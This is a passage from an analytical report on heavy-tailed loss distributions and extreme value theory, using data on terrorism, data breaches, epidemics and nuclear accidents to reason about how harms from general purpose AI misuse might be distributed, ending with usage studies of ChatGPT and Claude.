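Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, measures this slowness by asking how many observations are needed to make an average as stable as it would be with 30 observations from a normal distribution. His answer is 543 for a Pareto distribution with a = 3, and more than a billion for a near 1.14, which corresponds to the popular rule that 20% of people own 80% of the wealth. Both figures look too high because they rely on a shortcut formula. Calculating directly from his definition, which compares the average error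 of the sample mean, gives about 60 for a = 3, about 48,000 for a = 1.2, and a little over 1.5 million for a near 1.14. Taleb's conclusion still holds for the heaviest tails, where a sample that would be ample for a normal distribution is far too small. It is much weaker at a = 3, where about twice the usual sample is enough.

Heavy tails also change how a large total arises. Taleb (2020) imagines two people picked at random whose heights add up to 4.1 metres. Most likely both are about 2.05 metres tall. If two people have a combined wealth of $36 million, though, most likely one has nearly all of it. Cook, in a review of *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions*, calls this the principle of a single big jump, meaning that when a sum of heavy-tailed quantities is very large, one of them is probably responsible. *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, a textbook by Nair,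 Wierman and Zwart (2022), contrasts such "catastrophes" with the "conspiracies" of light-tailed quantities, in which many moderately bad events have to coincide. An assessor who expects trouble to build up gradually may therefore get no warning in the years before a disaster, and pooling such losses protects an insurer less than usual.

Taleb (2020) recommends estimating the mean indirectly, by using all the losses to estimate a and then calculating a/(a − 1). With 1,000 Pareto losses and a true mean of 6, about 95% of such estimates would fall between 4.6 and 8.7. That range is still wide, but the method accounts for losses too large to have appeared yet, and most of its estimates no longer fall below the true mean. However, it assumes that the same formula describes every loss, from the smallest to those that nobody has seen.

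### Extreme value theory

Few real losses follow a Pareto distribution all the way down to the smallest. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that models the largest values of a sample and extrapolates beyond them, requires a weaker assumption. It uses two theorems about the shape of the tail and does not model the ordinary losses.

Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett published the first theorem in 1928, and Boris Gnedenko completed it in 1943. It does for maxima what the central limit theorem does for averages. Take the largest of n independent losses from the same distribution, and rescale it so that it doesn't simply grow with n. If the result settles down to any distribution as n increases, apart from a single fixed value, that distribution belongs to one of three families:

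- the Fréchet family, for heavy tails such as the Pareto
- the Gumbel family, for many lighter tails, including the exponential and the normal
- the Weibull family, in a reversed form, for many distributions with a fixed upper limit

The Pareto case is short enough to work through. All n losses are below x with probability (1 − x^(−a))^n. Measuring x in multiples of the typical maximum, so that x = n^(1/a) y, turns this into (1 − y^(−a)/n)^n. As n grows, that expression approaches

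P(largest loss ≤ n^(1/a) y) → e^(−y^(−a))

which is the Fréchet distribution. With a = 1.2 and 1,000 losses, it gives a 6% chance that the largest is more than ten times its typical size of 316. For the exponential distribution, the chance that the largest of 1,000 is more than ten times its typical size of 41 is about 1 in 10²⁷. Someone who knows the typical worst case of an exponential process knows roughly how bad things can get, but with a Pareto process there is a serious chance of something far worse.

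Keeping only the maximum discards most of the useful data, since the second-largest flood of a wet year may be bigger than the largest of a dry one. The second theorem, which James Pickands, Guus Balkema and Laurens de Haan established in the 1970s, uses every loss above a high threshold u. For a very wide class of distributions, the amounts by which losses exceed u approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution:

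P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ (xi) sets the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and ξ = 1/a. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/σ). If ξ is negative, losses have a ceiling at u − σ/ξ. The Pareto distribution fits this form exactly above any threshold u, with σ = u/a. When a = 1.2, ξ is about 0.83.

The shape parameter ξ also determines how far a loss is likely to exceed the threshold. When ξ is below 1, the average excess over the threshold is σ/(1 − ξ). For the Pareto distribution with a = 1.2, this is five times the threshold, so losses above 10 average 60 and losses above 1,000 average 6,000. For the exponential distribution with mean 6, the average excess is always 6. This is why Taleb (2020) writes that a heavy-tailed process has no typical large deviation. Treating "a loss of over $1 billion" as a loss of about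 $1 billion would be roughly right for the exponential, but under the Pareto such losses would average $6 billion.

### Estimating the tail from a few extremes

To use the second theorem, an analyst has to choose a threshold, estimate ξ and σ from the losses above it, and extend the fitted curve beyond the data. Hydrologists do this to set the height of flood defences, and insurers do it for large claims. Choosing the threshold is difficult because the theorem holds only far out in the tail, where there are few data. A low threshold includes ordinary losses that don't fit the formula and bias the result, while a high one leaves so few losses that the estimates depend mostly on chance.

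Most analysts start with graphs when choosing a threshold. *A modeler's guide to extreme value software* (2022) describes two common graphs. The mean residual life plot shows the average excess over each possible threshold, which should follow a straight line wherever the generalized Pareto distribution applies. The threshold stability plot shows the estimate of ξ at each threshold, and these estimates should level off. The analyst picks the lowest threshold beyond which the pattern seems to hold, so two competent analysts can choose different thresholds from the same graph.

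The best-known way to estimate ξ for a heavy tail is Hill's estimator, which divides each loss above a threshold by the threshold, takes natural logarithms and averages them. For example, if the threshold is 10 and the losses above it are 11, 13, 18, 30 and 90, the logarithms of 1.1, 1.3, 1.8, 3 and 9 average 0.85, which puts a at about 1.2. If the largest loss had been 900 instead of 90 and the other four were unchanged, the average would have been 1.31 and a would have been 0.76, which implies an infinite mean.

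Taleb (2020) gives a real example of such a jump. On 12 August 2019, Argentina's stock market fell so sharply that that day's trading alone made the estimated tail much heavier. He points out that no single quiet day could show that a tail is light.

Larger samples reduce the problem but don't remove it. In a record of 1,000 Pareto losses with a = 1.2, about 63 exceed 10. By the formulas in Belzile and Davison's *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis* (2026), Hill's estimator of ξ = 1/a has a standard error of ξ/√63, or about 0.10, when it uses those 63 losses. The 95% range for a runs from roughly 0.96 to 1.6, so the data are not enough to determine whether the mean is finite. The true chance that a loss exceeds 10,000 is 1 in 63,000, but estimates within that range run from about 1 in a million to 1 in 12,000. Maximum likelihood, the standard alternative, does not assume in advance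 that the tail is heavy, but its standard error here is more than twice as large.

Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 ways to choose the threshold and tried most of them on summer rainfall in the Italian city of Padova, using records from 1878 to 2016. Estimates of the 100-year level, the daily rainfall that a summer's wettest day has a 1-in-100 chance of exceeding, ranged from 48 to 348 millimetres. The lowest is plainly wrong, since about 45 days in the record were wetter. Both extremes came from methods related to Hill's estimator, which treat the tail as heavy even when it isn't. Methods that fitted the generalized Pareto distribution by maximum likelihood or similar means agreed closely, giving between 108 and 125 millimetres. However, the record covers 139 summers, so estimating a 100-year level requires little extrapolation.

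Murphy, Tawn and Varty (2023), in *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes*, describe the River Nidd in northern England as the main example of a difficult threshold choice. The data are 154 peak flows above 65 cubic metres per second, from 1934 to 1969. With a threshold of 67, the estimate of ξ is 0.26, which implies a heavy tail and no limit to how large a flood can be. With a threshold of 149, selected by one of the automatic methods, the estimate is −0.15, which implies that flood size has an upper limit. The 95% interval for that second estimate runs from −1.00 to 0.70 because only about 15 floods exceeded the threshold. This range covers nearly every kind of tail that a hydrologist might consider, so it is almost no use to an engineer.

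Published margins of error can also be too narrow, because analysts often choose a threshold and then treat it as known. Murphy and colleagues tested this practice on simulated data, where they knew the true extreme value, and found that 95% intervals contained it only 79% to 83% of the time. When they resampled the data many times and chose a new threshold for each sample, the intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time and were about 50% wider. A safety standard based on the narrower intervals would understate the uncertainty.

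These examples are also milder than the Pareto distribution with a = 1.2. Belzile and Davison found that maximum likelihood performs worse once ξ reaches 0.5, which corresponds to a = 2, but they add that such heavy tails rarely occur in applications. Their illustration is rainfall, so the remark may not hold for wars, epidemics or cyberattacks.

### When ordinary losses and disasters have different causes

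So far, one process has produced small and large losses alike. Often that isn't true. A factory's minor injuries may come from slips and cuts, while its worst possible accident is an explosion. Statisticians describe such cases with a mixture, which combines an ordinary "body" with a rare, heavy-tailed component:

P(X > x) = (1 − q) × P(ordinary loss > x) + q × P(tail loss > x)

where q is the probability that a given loss comes from the dangerous component.

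Suppose that ordinary losses follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, but one loss in 10,000 comes from a Pareto distribution that starts at 10,000. The ordinary losses contribute about 1 to the expected loss, while the contribution of the Pareto losses depends on the tail exponent.

| Tail exponent of the rare component | Its contribution | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
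| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 6 | 7 |
| 1.05 | 21 | 22 |
| 1 or less | infinite | infinite |

An analyst with 1,000 losses has a 90% chance of seeing only ordinary ones. If so, the losses will average close to 1, and the largest will be about 7, whichever row of the table applies. The analyst can use them to set a rough upper limit on q, but can learn nothing from them about the tail exponent, because each loss is equally probable under every row.

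Extreme value theory also fails when applied to this record. The losses above any threshold fit an exponential tail very well, and the fitted curve gives a chance of e^(−10,000), effectively zero, for a loss above 10,000, while the true chance is 1 in 10,000. The theorem is still correct, because the heavy tail appears above a high enough threshold. But to observe 63 losses from the rare component, as in the earlier Pareto example, the analyst would need about 630,000 losses.

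Some models fit the body and the tail together and estimate the threshold between them from the data. Belzile and Davison warn that the body can then distort the estimate of the tail. When they fitted two such models to the Padova rainfall, the estimated ξ was 0.08 with one formula for ordinary rain and 0.16 with another, although the heaviest storms were the same. Murphy and colleagues left this approach out of their comparison because its results depend so strongly on the model for the body.

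Taleb (2020) writes that for very heavy tails "there is no evidence in the body". That is true of the mixture but too strong as a general rule. If a single Pareto distribution describes all the losses, every loss helps to estimate a, and Taleb's own indirect method depends on this. Nair and colleagues make the same distinction, with one chapter on fitting a power law to a whole distribution, subtitled "Listen to the Body", and another on fitting only the tail, subtitled "Let the Tail Do the Talking". An analyst therefore needs to know whether small and large losses share a cause, and has to learn this from something other than the loss record.

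For general purpose AI, whether small losses are informative about large ones probably depends on the harm. Wrong answers about recipes have little in common with deliberate attempts to start an epidemic, so we would learn almost nothing about such attempts from a million wrong answers. A coding error that usually inconveniences one customer but could occasionally stop a whole payment network is more like the single Pareto process, so its frequent small failures may be informative about its rare large ones.

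### Limits of the mathematics

Extrapolation assumes that the process behind past losses will continue. The estimate of the 1,000-year flood on the Nidd applies only if the river behaves as it did between 1934 and 1969, without a new dam upstream or a change in the climate. Statisticians can allow for gradual trends by letting the threshold or the parameters vary over time, but this takes more data, and extremes are scarce. These adjustments can't account for a new kind of loss. The basic theorems also assume that losses are independent, but extremes often cluster, as when one storm causes floods on several days in a row. Statisticians traditionally handle this by keeping only the largest value in each cluster.

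The theorems describe a limit, and real data can be far from it. The normal distribution is the standard example. Its tail has ξ = 0 in theory, but Belzile and Davison note that it approaches this limit so slowly that the fitted value is negative in practice, which would wrongly suggest that the distribution has a maximum possible value. Murphy and colleagues simulated samples of 2,000 normal observations and extrapolated to the value that only one observation in 200,000 exceeds. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 51% of the time, and 76% after they accounted for uncertainty in the threshold.

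Real losses are bounded, since an epidemic can't kill more people than are alive and a company can't lose more money than exists. Their mean and variance therefore can't be infinite. But if a = 1.2 and no loss can exceed a million, the mean falls only from 6 to 5.7. The cap also limits the sample average's errors, but only about one loss in 16 million would reach it, so the average of 1,000 losses behaves much as it would without a cap.

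When a is below 1, a bound on losses makes the expected loss finite, but its value depends mainly on the assumed maximum. With a = 0.8, the mean is about 75 if losses are capped at a million and about 312 if they are capped at a billion. The loss record provides little evidence about the maximum, so an analyst who replaces "infinite" with a definite figure has to defend the choice, for example by counting how many people live within reach of a hazard.

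A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, can also be mistaken for a power law. All its moments are finite, including the mean and the variance, and its tail eventually falls faster than any Pareto tail. But the two can be hard to tell apart over the range of losses that a record covers. The table compares the Pareto distribution (a = 1.2) with a log-normal distribution that has the same median and mean.

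| Size of loss | Chance of a larger one, Pareto | Chance of a larger one, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 250 | 1 in 205 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 41,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 63,000 | 1 in 66 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 900 billion |

In a record of 1,000 losses, about four would exceed 100 under the Pareto distribution and about five under the log-normal, which is too small a difference to tell the two apart. Only the log-normal allows losses below 1, but an analyst who has set aside the smaller losses as irrelevant to the tail can't use that difference. The two distributions' estimates of the chance that a loss exceeds 10,000 differ by a factor of about a thousand.

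How much the choice between the log-normal and the Pareto matters depends on the log-normal's spread and on the question. Taleb (2018) argues that the choice often matters little in practice, because a log-normal with a large spread behaves much like a power law. For the log-normal in the table, the worst 1% of losses make up 22% of the total, compared with 46% for the Pareto, and the average of 1,000 losses has a standard error of only about 10%. An assessor estimating the expected loss could use the sample average if the log-normal were right, but would probably underestimate the harm if the Pareto were. Estimating the probability of a loss of 10,000 requires knowing which distribution is right, and 1,000 recorded losses are unlikely to be enough to tell.

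## Do the harms of dual-use technologies have heavy tails?

There is no long record of losses from AI, so evidence about the shape of their tail has to come from other hazards. Researchers have fitted distributions to the severity of terrorist attacks, data breaches, epidemics and nuclear accidents, and most of the estimated tail exponents lie between 0.3 and 2. If those estimates are right, a few events dominate the total harm, and where the exponent is below 1, the average severity does not converge as more events are recorded. But a log-normal distribution fits some of the same records equally well, and AI may not resemble these hazards.

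### Terrorism

Terrorists mostly misuse ordinary technology, such as fertiliser, trucks and, in 2001, airliners. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) uses a database in which each entry is an attack on one target, in one city, on one day. It lists 9,101 fatal attacks from 1968 to mid-2006, which killed 4.35 people on average. The attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people, 87 standard deviations above that average. Under an exponential distribution with the same mean, the chance of a given attack killing that many people or more is e^(−632), or effectively zero. Researchers who studied typical attacks therefore set 9/11 aside as an outlier.

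Clauset and colleagues also tested a standard model of the time, which predicted the number of attacks in a country from its income, politics, region and past attacks. When they refitted it to predict deaths, its highest prediction for any attack was below 10, because it described typical attacks, which kill few people.

For terrorist attacks that killed at least 12 people, one study found that deaths followed a power law with a density exponent of 2.38. Papers on terrorism usually report this exponent, which is one higher than the tail exponent, so the tail exponent is 1.38, with a standard error of 0.06. Attacks with at least ten times as many deaths are about 24 times rarer. When estimated over two-year windows, the tail exponent stayed near 1 until 1998 and near 1.5 afterwards. The shift probably reflects a change in the records, because the database began to include many more domestic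 attacks in 1998.

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, asked how surprising 9/11 should have been. Their data covered 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007, of which 994 killed at least ten people. Above ten deaths, the density exponent was 2.4 and the tail exponent 1.4, give or take 0.1. A rough answer takes only a few lines. The chance that an attack with at least ten deaths kills 2,749 or more is

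(2,749/10)^(−1.4) ≈ 1 in 2,600

so 994 such attacks produce 0.38 events of that size on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or about 32%.

This calculation takes the exponent as exactly 1.4 and the power law as certain. To allow for uncertainty, Clauset and Woodard used a bootstrap, a method that resamples the data many times to see how much the answer varies:

1. Remove 9/11 from the data, so that it can't raise the estimate of its own probability.
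2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the remaining attacks, at random and with replacement. Some attacks will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Fit a tail model to the attacks in the new sample that lie above a threshold, which is either fixed at ten deaths or chosen afresh each time.
4. Use the fitted model to calculate the chance that at least one attack in the tail kills 2,749 people or more.
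5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thousands of times. The average of the results is the estimate, and their spread gives the margin of error.

They ran the procedure with three tail models, including the stretched exponential, which falls faster than a power law but more slowly than an ordinary exponential. They then used the same models to forecast the chance of another attack on that scale between 2012 and 2021, under three assumptions about the yearly number of deadly attacks.

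| Tail model (threshold of ten deaths) | Chance of a 9/11-sized attack, 1968–2007 (90% interval) | Forecast, 400 attacks a year | Forecast, 2,000 a year | Forecast, 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% (20–41%) | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% (12–27%) | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Log-normal | 11% (6–17%) | 4% | 19% | 64% |

With a variable threshold, the power law gave a 35% chance of an attack at least as deadly as 9/11, with an interval from 18% to 67%. Across the three models, the historical estimates range from 11% to 35%. Even 11% is far above the 1% that Clauset and Woodard would have called statistically unlikely, so 9/11 was not an outlier under any of the models. Clauset and colleagues had rejected the log-normal in 2007, but Clauset and Woodard found no significant difference when they compared it directly with the power law above ten deaths.

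The estimates are less stable when fitted to other data or to only part of the record. The Global Terrorism Database uses a broader definition that includes some genocidal and criminal killings, and its fitted tail exponent is 1.91 above 39 deaths. A power law fits this database poorly, perhaps because many sources round death tolls to numbers like 20 or 100. The estimated chance is 53%, with an interval from 12% to 85%. For attacks in wealthy countries, the estimate was 3% when Clauset and Woodard used an algorithm to choose the threshold and 23% when they fixed it at ten deaths.

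International attacks, in which the attacker and the target come from different countries, seem to have a heavier tail. Their density exponent is 1.93, so the tail exponent is 0.93, which, taken literally, implies an infinite mean. The estimated chance of a 9/11-sized attack rises to 48%. However, the "international" data are the records from before 1998, which were mainly international, so some of the difference could come from how people compiled the records.

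The type of weapon matters too. In the table below, the number of attacks and the tail exponents come from Clauset and colleagues, who counted people killed or injured. The probabilities are Clauset and Woodard's estimates for deaths.

| Weapon | Attacks | Tail exponent | Chance of a 9/11-sized attack, 1968–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological | 19 | 0.5 | 2% |
| Fire | 133 | 0.9 | 14% |
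| Other or unknown | 1,000 | 1.2 | 6% |
| Firearms | 4,603 | 1.4 | 12% |
| Explosives | 4,869 | 1.5 | 37% |
| Knives | 254 | 1.6 | 1% |

Chemical and biological attacks have by far the heaviest tail, though the estimate is based on 19 cases. The largest is the sarin attack in Tokyo, and Clauset and colleagues consider its recorded total of about 5,000 casualties too high. But a heavy tail dominates the risk only if the events in it are frequent enough, and terrorists have seldom used these weapons. They therefore add little to the overall danger in the historical record, while explosives, which have a lighter tail, contribute far more.

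No attack between 2012 and 2021 killed as many people in one place on one day as 9/11 did in New York. The closest was probably Islamic State's massacre of captured Iraqi cadets near Tikrit in June 2014, which killed an estimated 1,100 to 1,700 people. The group's assault on the Yazidis of Sinjar that August killed thousands, but in many villages over several days, so it would count as separate events under the database's rules.

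This outcome is a weak test of the forecast. At 2,000 attacks a year, the power law gave a 54% chance of no such event and the log-normal gave 81%, so the absence of one favours the log-normal by only 1.5 to 1. Deadly attacks were probably more frequent than that for much of the decade, which makes the evidence somewhat stronger. At 10,000 a year, it would favour the log-normal by about 6 to 1. On the other hand, the death toll of the Tikrit massacre falls in the wide gap between 9/11 and the second-deadliest attack in the data to 2007, which killed about 500 people, so 9/11 now looks less isolated than it did.

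### Data breaches

Data breaches resemble AI in that both involve digital files, which cost almost nothing to copy. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) analysed 956 breaches, mostly in the United States, between 2000 and November 2008. For breaches that lost more than about 70,000 personal records, the size distribution had a tail exponent of 0.7 ± 0.1. The number of breaches rose steeply until July 2006 and then levelled off, but the distribution of sizes stayed much the same. It also looked the same for businesses, schools, governments and medical institutions.

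When the exponent is below 1, total losses grow faster than the number of breaches, because a larger set of breaches is more likely to include an enormous one. With an exponent of 0.7, twice as many breaches typically mean 2.7 times as many lost records. The internet could therefore seem to be getting more dangerous even if breaches kept happening at a constant rate and hackers became no more skilful.

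Maillart and Sornette also explained where the exponent might come from. The sizes of organisations follow a power law with a tail exponent of about 1. The size of the largest breaches grows roughly as the number of employees to the power of 1.3, so an organisation ten times as large can lose 20 times as many records. If a thief who breaks in can take all the records almost as easily as a few, the tail exponent of the losses should be about 1/1.3, or 0.77, which is close to the observed figure.

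*Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) complicates this account. It studied about a decade of American breaches and found that their sizes fit a log-normal distribution. It also found that neither the size nor the frequency of breaches had increased, contrary to the common belief that they were getting worse. A few huge breaches had created the impression of a trend, as sometimes happens with heavy-tailed distributions.

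Counting records is also a crude way to measure harm, because it counts a stolen medical history the same as a stolen card number, even though only the card number can be replaced. Eling and Wirfs, in *What Are the Actual Costs of Cyber Risk Events?* (2019), used financial losses instead. They modelled extreme cyber losses with the generalized Pareto distribution, separately from everyday losses.

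### Epidemics

Natural epidemics are relevant to misuse because an engineered pathogen could spread from person to person in the same way. In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) collected data on 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to the 25 epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths and estimated ξ at 1.62 (standard error 0.52). This gives a tail exponent of 0.62, with a 95% range of about 0.4 to 1.7. The mean is infinite if the exponent is 1 or less, so the data suggest an infinite mean but don't establish it.

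An epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive, so Cirillo and Taleb rescale the death tolls. Their formula barely changes the tolls in the record but maps 7.7 billion, the world's population, to infinity. They fit an unbounded distribution to the rescaled tolls and convert it back, which gives a finite mean. For epidemics above the threshold, that mean is 20.1 million deaths, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million. For epidemics of all sizes, it is 7 million, compared with 4.9 million.

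Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same data and found no good evidence for a power law. A log-normal distribution fitted all 72 epidemics, whereas a power law, with a tail exponent of 0.34, fitted only the 43 with more than about 33,000 deaths. When Corral generated artificial records from the log-normal and plotted them in the ways Cirillo and Taleb had used to diagnose a power law, they looked just like the real record.

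Corral also doubts that the record is complete. It contains only one epidemic between 735 and 1485, the Black Death, but about one every two years after 2000. Historians have surely missed many medieval epidemics, and they have probably missed smaller ones more often than larger ones.

Corral's log-normal has such a wide spread that, even with deaths capped at the world's population, its mean is about 14 million deaths per epidemic, nearly three times the average in the record. The choice of distribution affects estimates of the very worst epidemics, but the historical average is too low under both.

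Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, assembled a larger record of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, 182 of them with known death tolls. They measured each epidemic's intensity, the share of the world's population it killed per year, and estimated a tail exponent of 0.71. They left out later epidemics because vaccines and treatments had changed how epidemics ended. Because the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold, they allowed the frequency to change over time but kept the distribution of intensity fixed.

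Marani and colleagues estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would now occur about once in 879 years. They originally published a figure of 400 years, then corrected it without changing the tail exponent. Besides the exponent, an analyst needs to know how often events happen and where the tail begins, and an error in either can double the estimated danger.

### Nuclear accidents

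Nuclear power is a classic dual-use technology, and the 2011 Fukushima disaster accounts for nearly 60% of the estimated total cost of 174 nuclear accidents from 1946 to 2014. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) estimates the cost of each accident in 2013 dollars, counting $6 million for every death.

Nuclear accidents became less frequent from the 1970s onwards, and their typical cost fell. Among those that cost more than $20 million, the median was $283 million before 1980 and $77 million afterwards. But the tail grew heavier. Before 1980, the probability of an accident exceeding a given cost fell exponentially as that cost rose, while the 59 accidents after 1980 follow a power law with a tail exponent of about 0.55. An assessor who tracked only the median would have seen steady progress. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that reforms after the Three Mile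 Island accident of 1979 prevented moderate accidents but not extreme ones. Better reporting of small accidents after 1980 could also explain part of the change.

*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) casts doubt on this trend. It divides accidents between 1957 and 2011 into five periods and finds a tail exponent near 0.7 in all of them. Wheatley and colleagues had a larger database, but it contains only 44 accidents before 1980 that cost more than $20 million, too few to be sure of the tail's shape.

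The 2012 paper also compares the record with engineers' safety analyses, which calculate risk from sequences of possible failures. Those analyses implied a tail exponent above 2, and hence a finite mean and variance. Safety analysts reasonably reply, as Wheatley and colleagues report, that many such analyses cover only normal operation or faults that begin inside the plant, so the method may be sound even though its usual scope is too narrow. That scope would exclude a tsunami like the one that struck Fukushima.

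Even a power law may understate the severity of the worst nuclear accidents. Four accidents, including Chernobyl and Fukushima, released far more radiation than a power law fitted to the smaller ones would predict. Wheatley and colleagues call such events "dragon-kings", meaning extremes produced by a different process than smaller events, perhaps because an accident becomes uncontrollable beyond a certain point. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) reaches the same conclusion about the largest accidents. The evidence is fairly thin, since the radiation analysis used 15 accidents and a similar test on costs was not significant at the 5% level.

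The table compares the main estimates.

| Study | Measure and threshold | Tail exponent | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset and Woodard | Deaths in terrorist attacks, at least 10 | 1.4 | A log-normal fits as well |
| Maillart and Sornette | Records lost in data breaches, above 70,000 | 0.7 | Later work found a log-normal |
| Cirillo and Taleb | Deaths in epidemics, above 200,000 | 0.62 | Incomplete record; a log-normal fits as well |
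| Marani and colleagues | Share of world population killed per year by an epidemic | 0.71 | The record ends in 1945 |
| Wheatley and colleagues | Cost of nuclear accidents after 1980, above $20 million | 0.55 | Only 59 accidents |

### Does the pattern carry over to AI?

These hazards are a biased sample of technologies, because researchers tend to study the tails of hazards that have already produced famous disasters. Many other hazards have thin tails. Cirillo and Taleb contrast epidemics with car accidents, heart attacks and falls from ladders. General purpose AI probably produces harms of both kinds. A chatbot's bad recipe resembles a fall from a ladder, since one person's ruined dinner doesn't affect anyone else's, whereas the harm from a pathogen designed with AI's help would spread as it does in an epidemic.

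The case for a heavy tail is strongest where an AI system's harms can spread, most simply by copying. Maillart and Sornette explain the heavy tail in data breaches using only the very unequal sizes of organisations and a thief's ability to take a million records as easily as a hundred. AI is similar because a few models serve a very large share of users and every copy of a model has the same flaws. If a flaw harms a fixed fraction of a model's users, harm will be about as unequally distributed as users are across models. This argument assumes that the flaw causes harm before anyone fixes it, but it doesn't depend on AI resembling nuclear reactors.

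Harm can also spread through cascades. Suppose each failure triggers r further failures on average, for example because one AI agent's wrong output becomes another agent's input. If r is 0.5, a cascade contains two failures on average, and very large cascades are exponentially rare. If r is 0.99, the average is 100. As r approaches 1, the distribution of cascade sizes approaches a power law with a tail exponent of ½. A small change in how closely systems depend on one another could therefore turn a thin tail into a very heavy one, even though most cascades would still stop after one or two failures.

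Perrier models a system that is harmless until a control parameter passes a critical value, at which point the system jumps to a harmful state. The parameter, which might be the computing resources given to an AI system or the intensity of an attack on it, varies at random. The loss is zero below the critical value and then depends on z, the amount by which the parameter exceeds that value.

The paper's worked example comes from catastrophe theory, the mathematics of sudden jumps. When a parameter exceeds its critical value by z, the system jumps to a new state whose distance from the old one grows as the square root of z. If the loss is proportional to that distance, a very large loss requires a very large z. If the chance of exceeding the critical value by more than z falls as z^(−b), the chance of a loss above y falls as y^(−2b), so the loss has a thinner tail than the parameter. The threshold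 makes the harm sudden, but the harm has a heavy tail only if the modeller assumes that the parameter has one.

Perrier's theorem requires the loss to be greatest just past the threshold. If the loss varies as z^(−m), where z is the distance past the threshold, a loss above y requires a z smaller than y^(−1/m). For almost any smooth distribution of the parameter, the chance of landing in that narrow band is roughly proportional to its width, so the losses are heavy-tailed and follow a power law with tail exponent 1/m. But it's hard to think of an AI system that does the most damage when it has barely crossed a threshold, and the paper offers no data showing that one exists.

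The main argument against borrowing an exponent from another field is that exponents depend on mechanisms, which AI may change. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (Clauset and Wiegel, 2009) discusses two explanations of the power law in terrorism. In one, longer planning makes an attack exponentially more severe but also gives the authorities more time to stop it. If the potential death toll doubles with every month of planning and 62% of the remaining plots fail each month, the death tolls of the attacks that go ahead have a tail exponent of 1.4, as in the data.

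If AI halved the planning time and the police still stopped 62% of plots each month, the tail exponent in this example would fall from 1.4 to 0.7. The chance that an attack with at least ten deaths reached the scale of 9/11 would rise from 1 in 2,600 to about 1 in 50. But if the police also used AI and stopped 86% of plots each month, the exponent would return to 1.4.

The other explanation, which Clauset and Wiegel generalise from earlier work by Neil Johnson and colleagues, is that terrorist cells merge and break apart at random. This produces a power law in cell sizes. If an attack's severity is proportional to the size of the cell behind it, the tail exponent is 1.5. AI could break that proportionality by letting one person do the work of a large cell, and the historical exponent would then be no guide to future attacks.

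AI could also increase the danger by making attacks more common, without changing any exponent. Clauset and Woodard estimated a 2% chance of a chemical or biological attack on the scale of 9/11. If chemical and biological attacks had been ten times as frequent, with the same distribution of severity, that estimate would have been roughly 20%.

Defenders also adapt. When many people use one company's model, a dangerous flaw can reach all of them, but the company can also correct it for everyone at once after discovering it. This works less well for models that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies. Adaptation may also affect small and large harms differently, as the nuclear record suggests. If developers learn mainly from frequent failures, they could make typical conversations safer while leaving rare disasters as likely as before.

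*Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) proposes borrowing a "lookalike" distribution from a comparable technology when there is no long record, then revising it as data on AI arrive. To model an AI-controlled warehouse robot, for instance, an analyst could start with the performance of conventional robots and add a small probability of an extreme failure whose size follows a generalized Pareto distribution. Experts estimate both that probability and how heavy the tail is.

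The method makes the assumptions explicit, so others can challenge them. After a thousand tasks without an extreme failure, the analyst could estimate that the probability of such a failure is below about 0.3% per task, but would still be using the tail that the experts chose at the start.

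## How much of AI use is misuse, and how is the harm distributed?

AI's own record of misuse is short but growing, so distributions borrowed from other fields stand in for it. Developers now publish studies of how people ordinarily use their models and reports on the people they catch misusing them. These publications support the view that most use is harmless, but they don't establish what share is harmful or how much damage it does.

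### What people ordinarily do

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used an automated system to sort a representative sample of conversations by topic. Practical guidance, writing and seeking information made up nearly 80% of them, while programming was a relatively small share. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), the same three topics still led a year later, although making and analysing images and other media had grown to 7.8% of messages.

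Anthropic's model Claude has a different user base. Coding was its leading use in February 2026, at 35% of a sample of a million conversations described in The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. Anthropic (2026) counted more than 3,000 work tasks, of which the ten most common made up 24% of conversations. The Decoder reports that this share had fallen to 19% by February. An assessor who tested Claude on its ten most common tasks would therefore cover less than a fifth of its traffic.

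Studies like these are poorly suited to finding rare misuse. The ChatGPT study examined 1.58 million messages, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. People were sending over 2.5 billion messages a day at the time, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. If one message in ten million were a request for help with a serious crime, ChatGPT would have received about 250 such requests a day, but a random sample of 1.58 million messages would have had an 85% chance of containing none.

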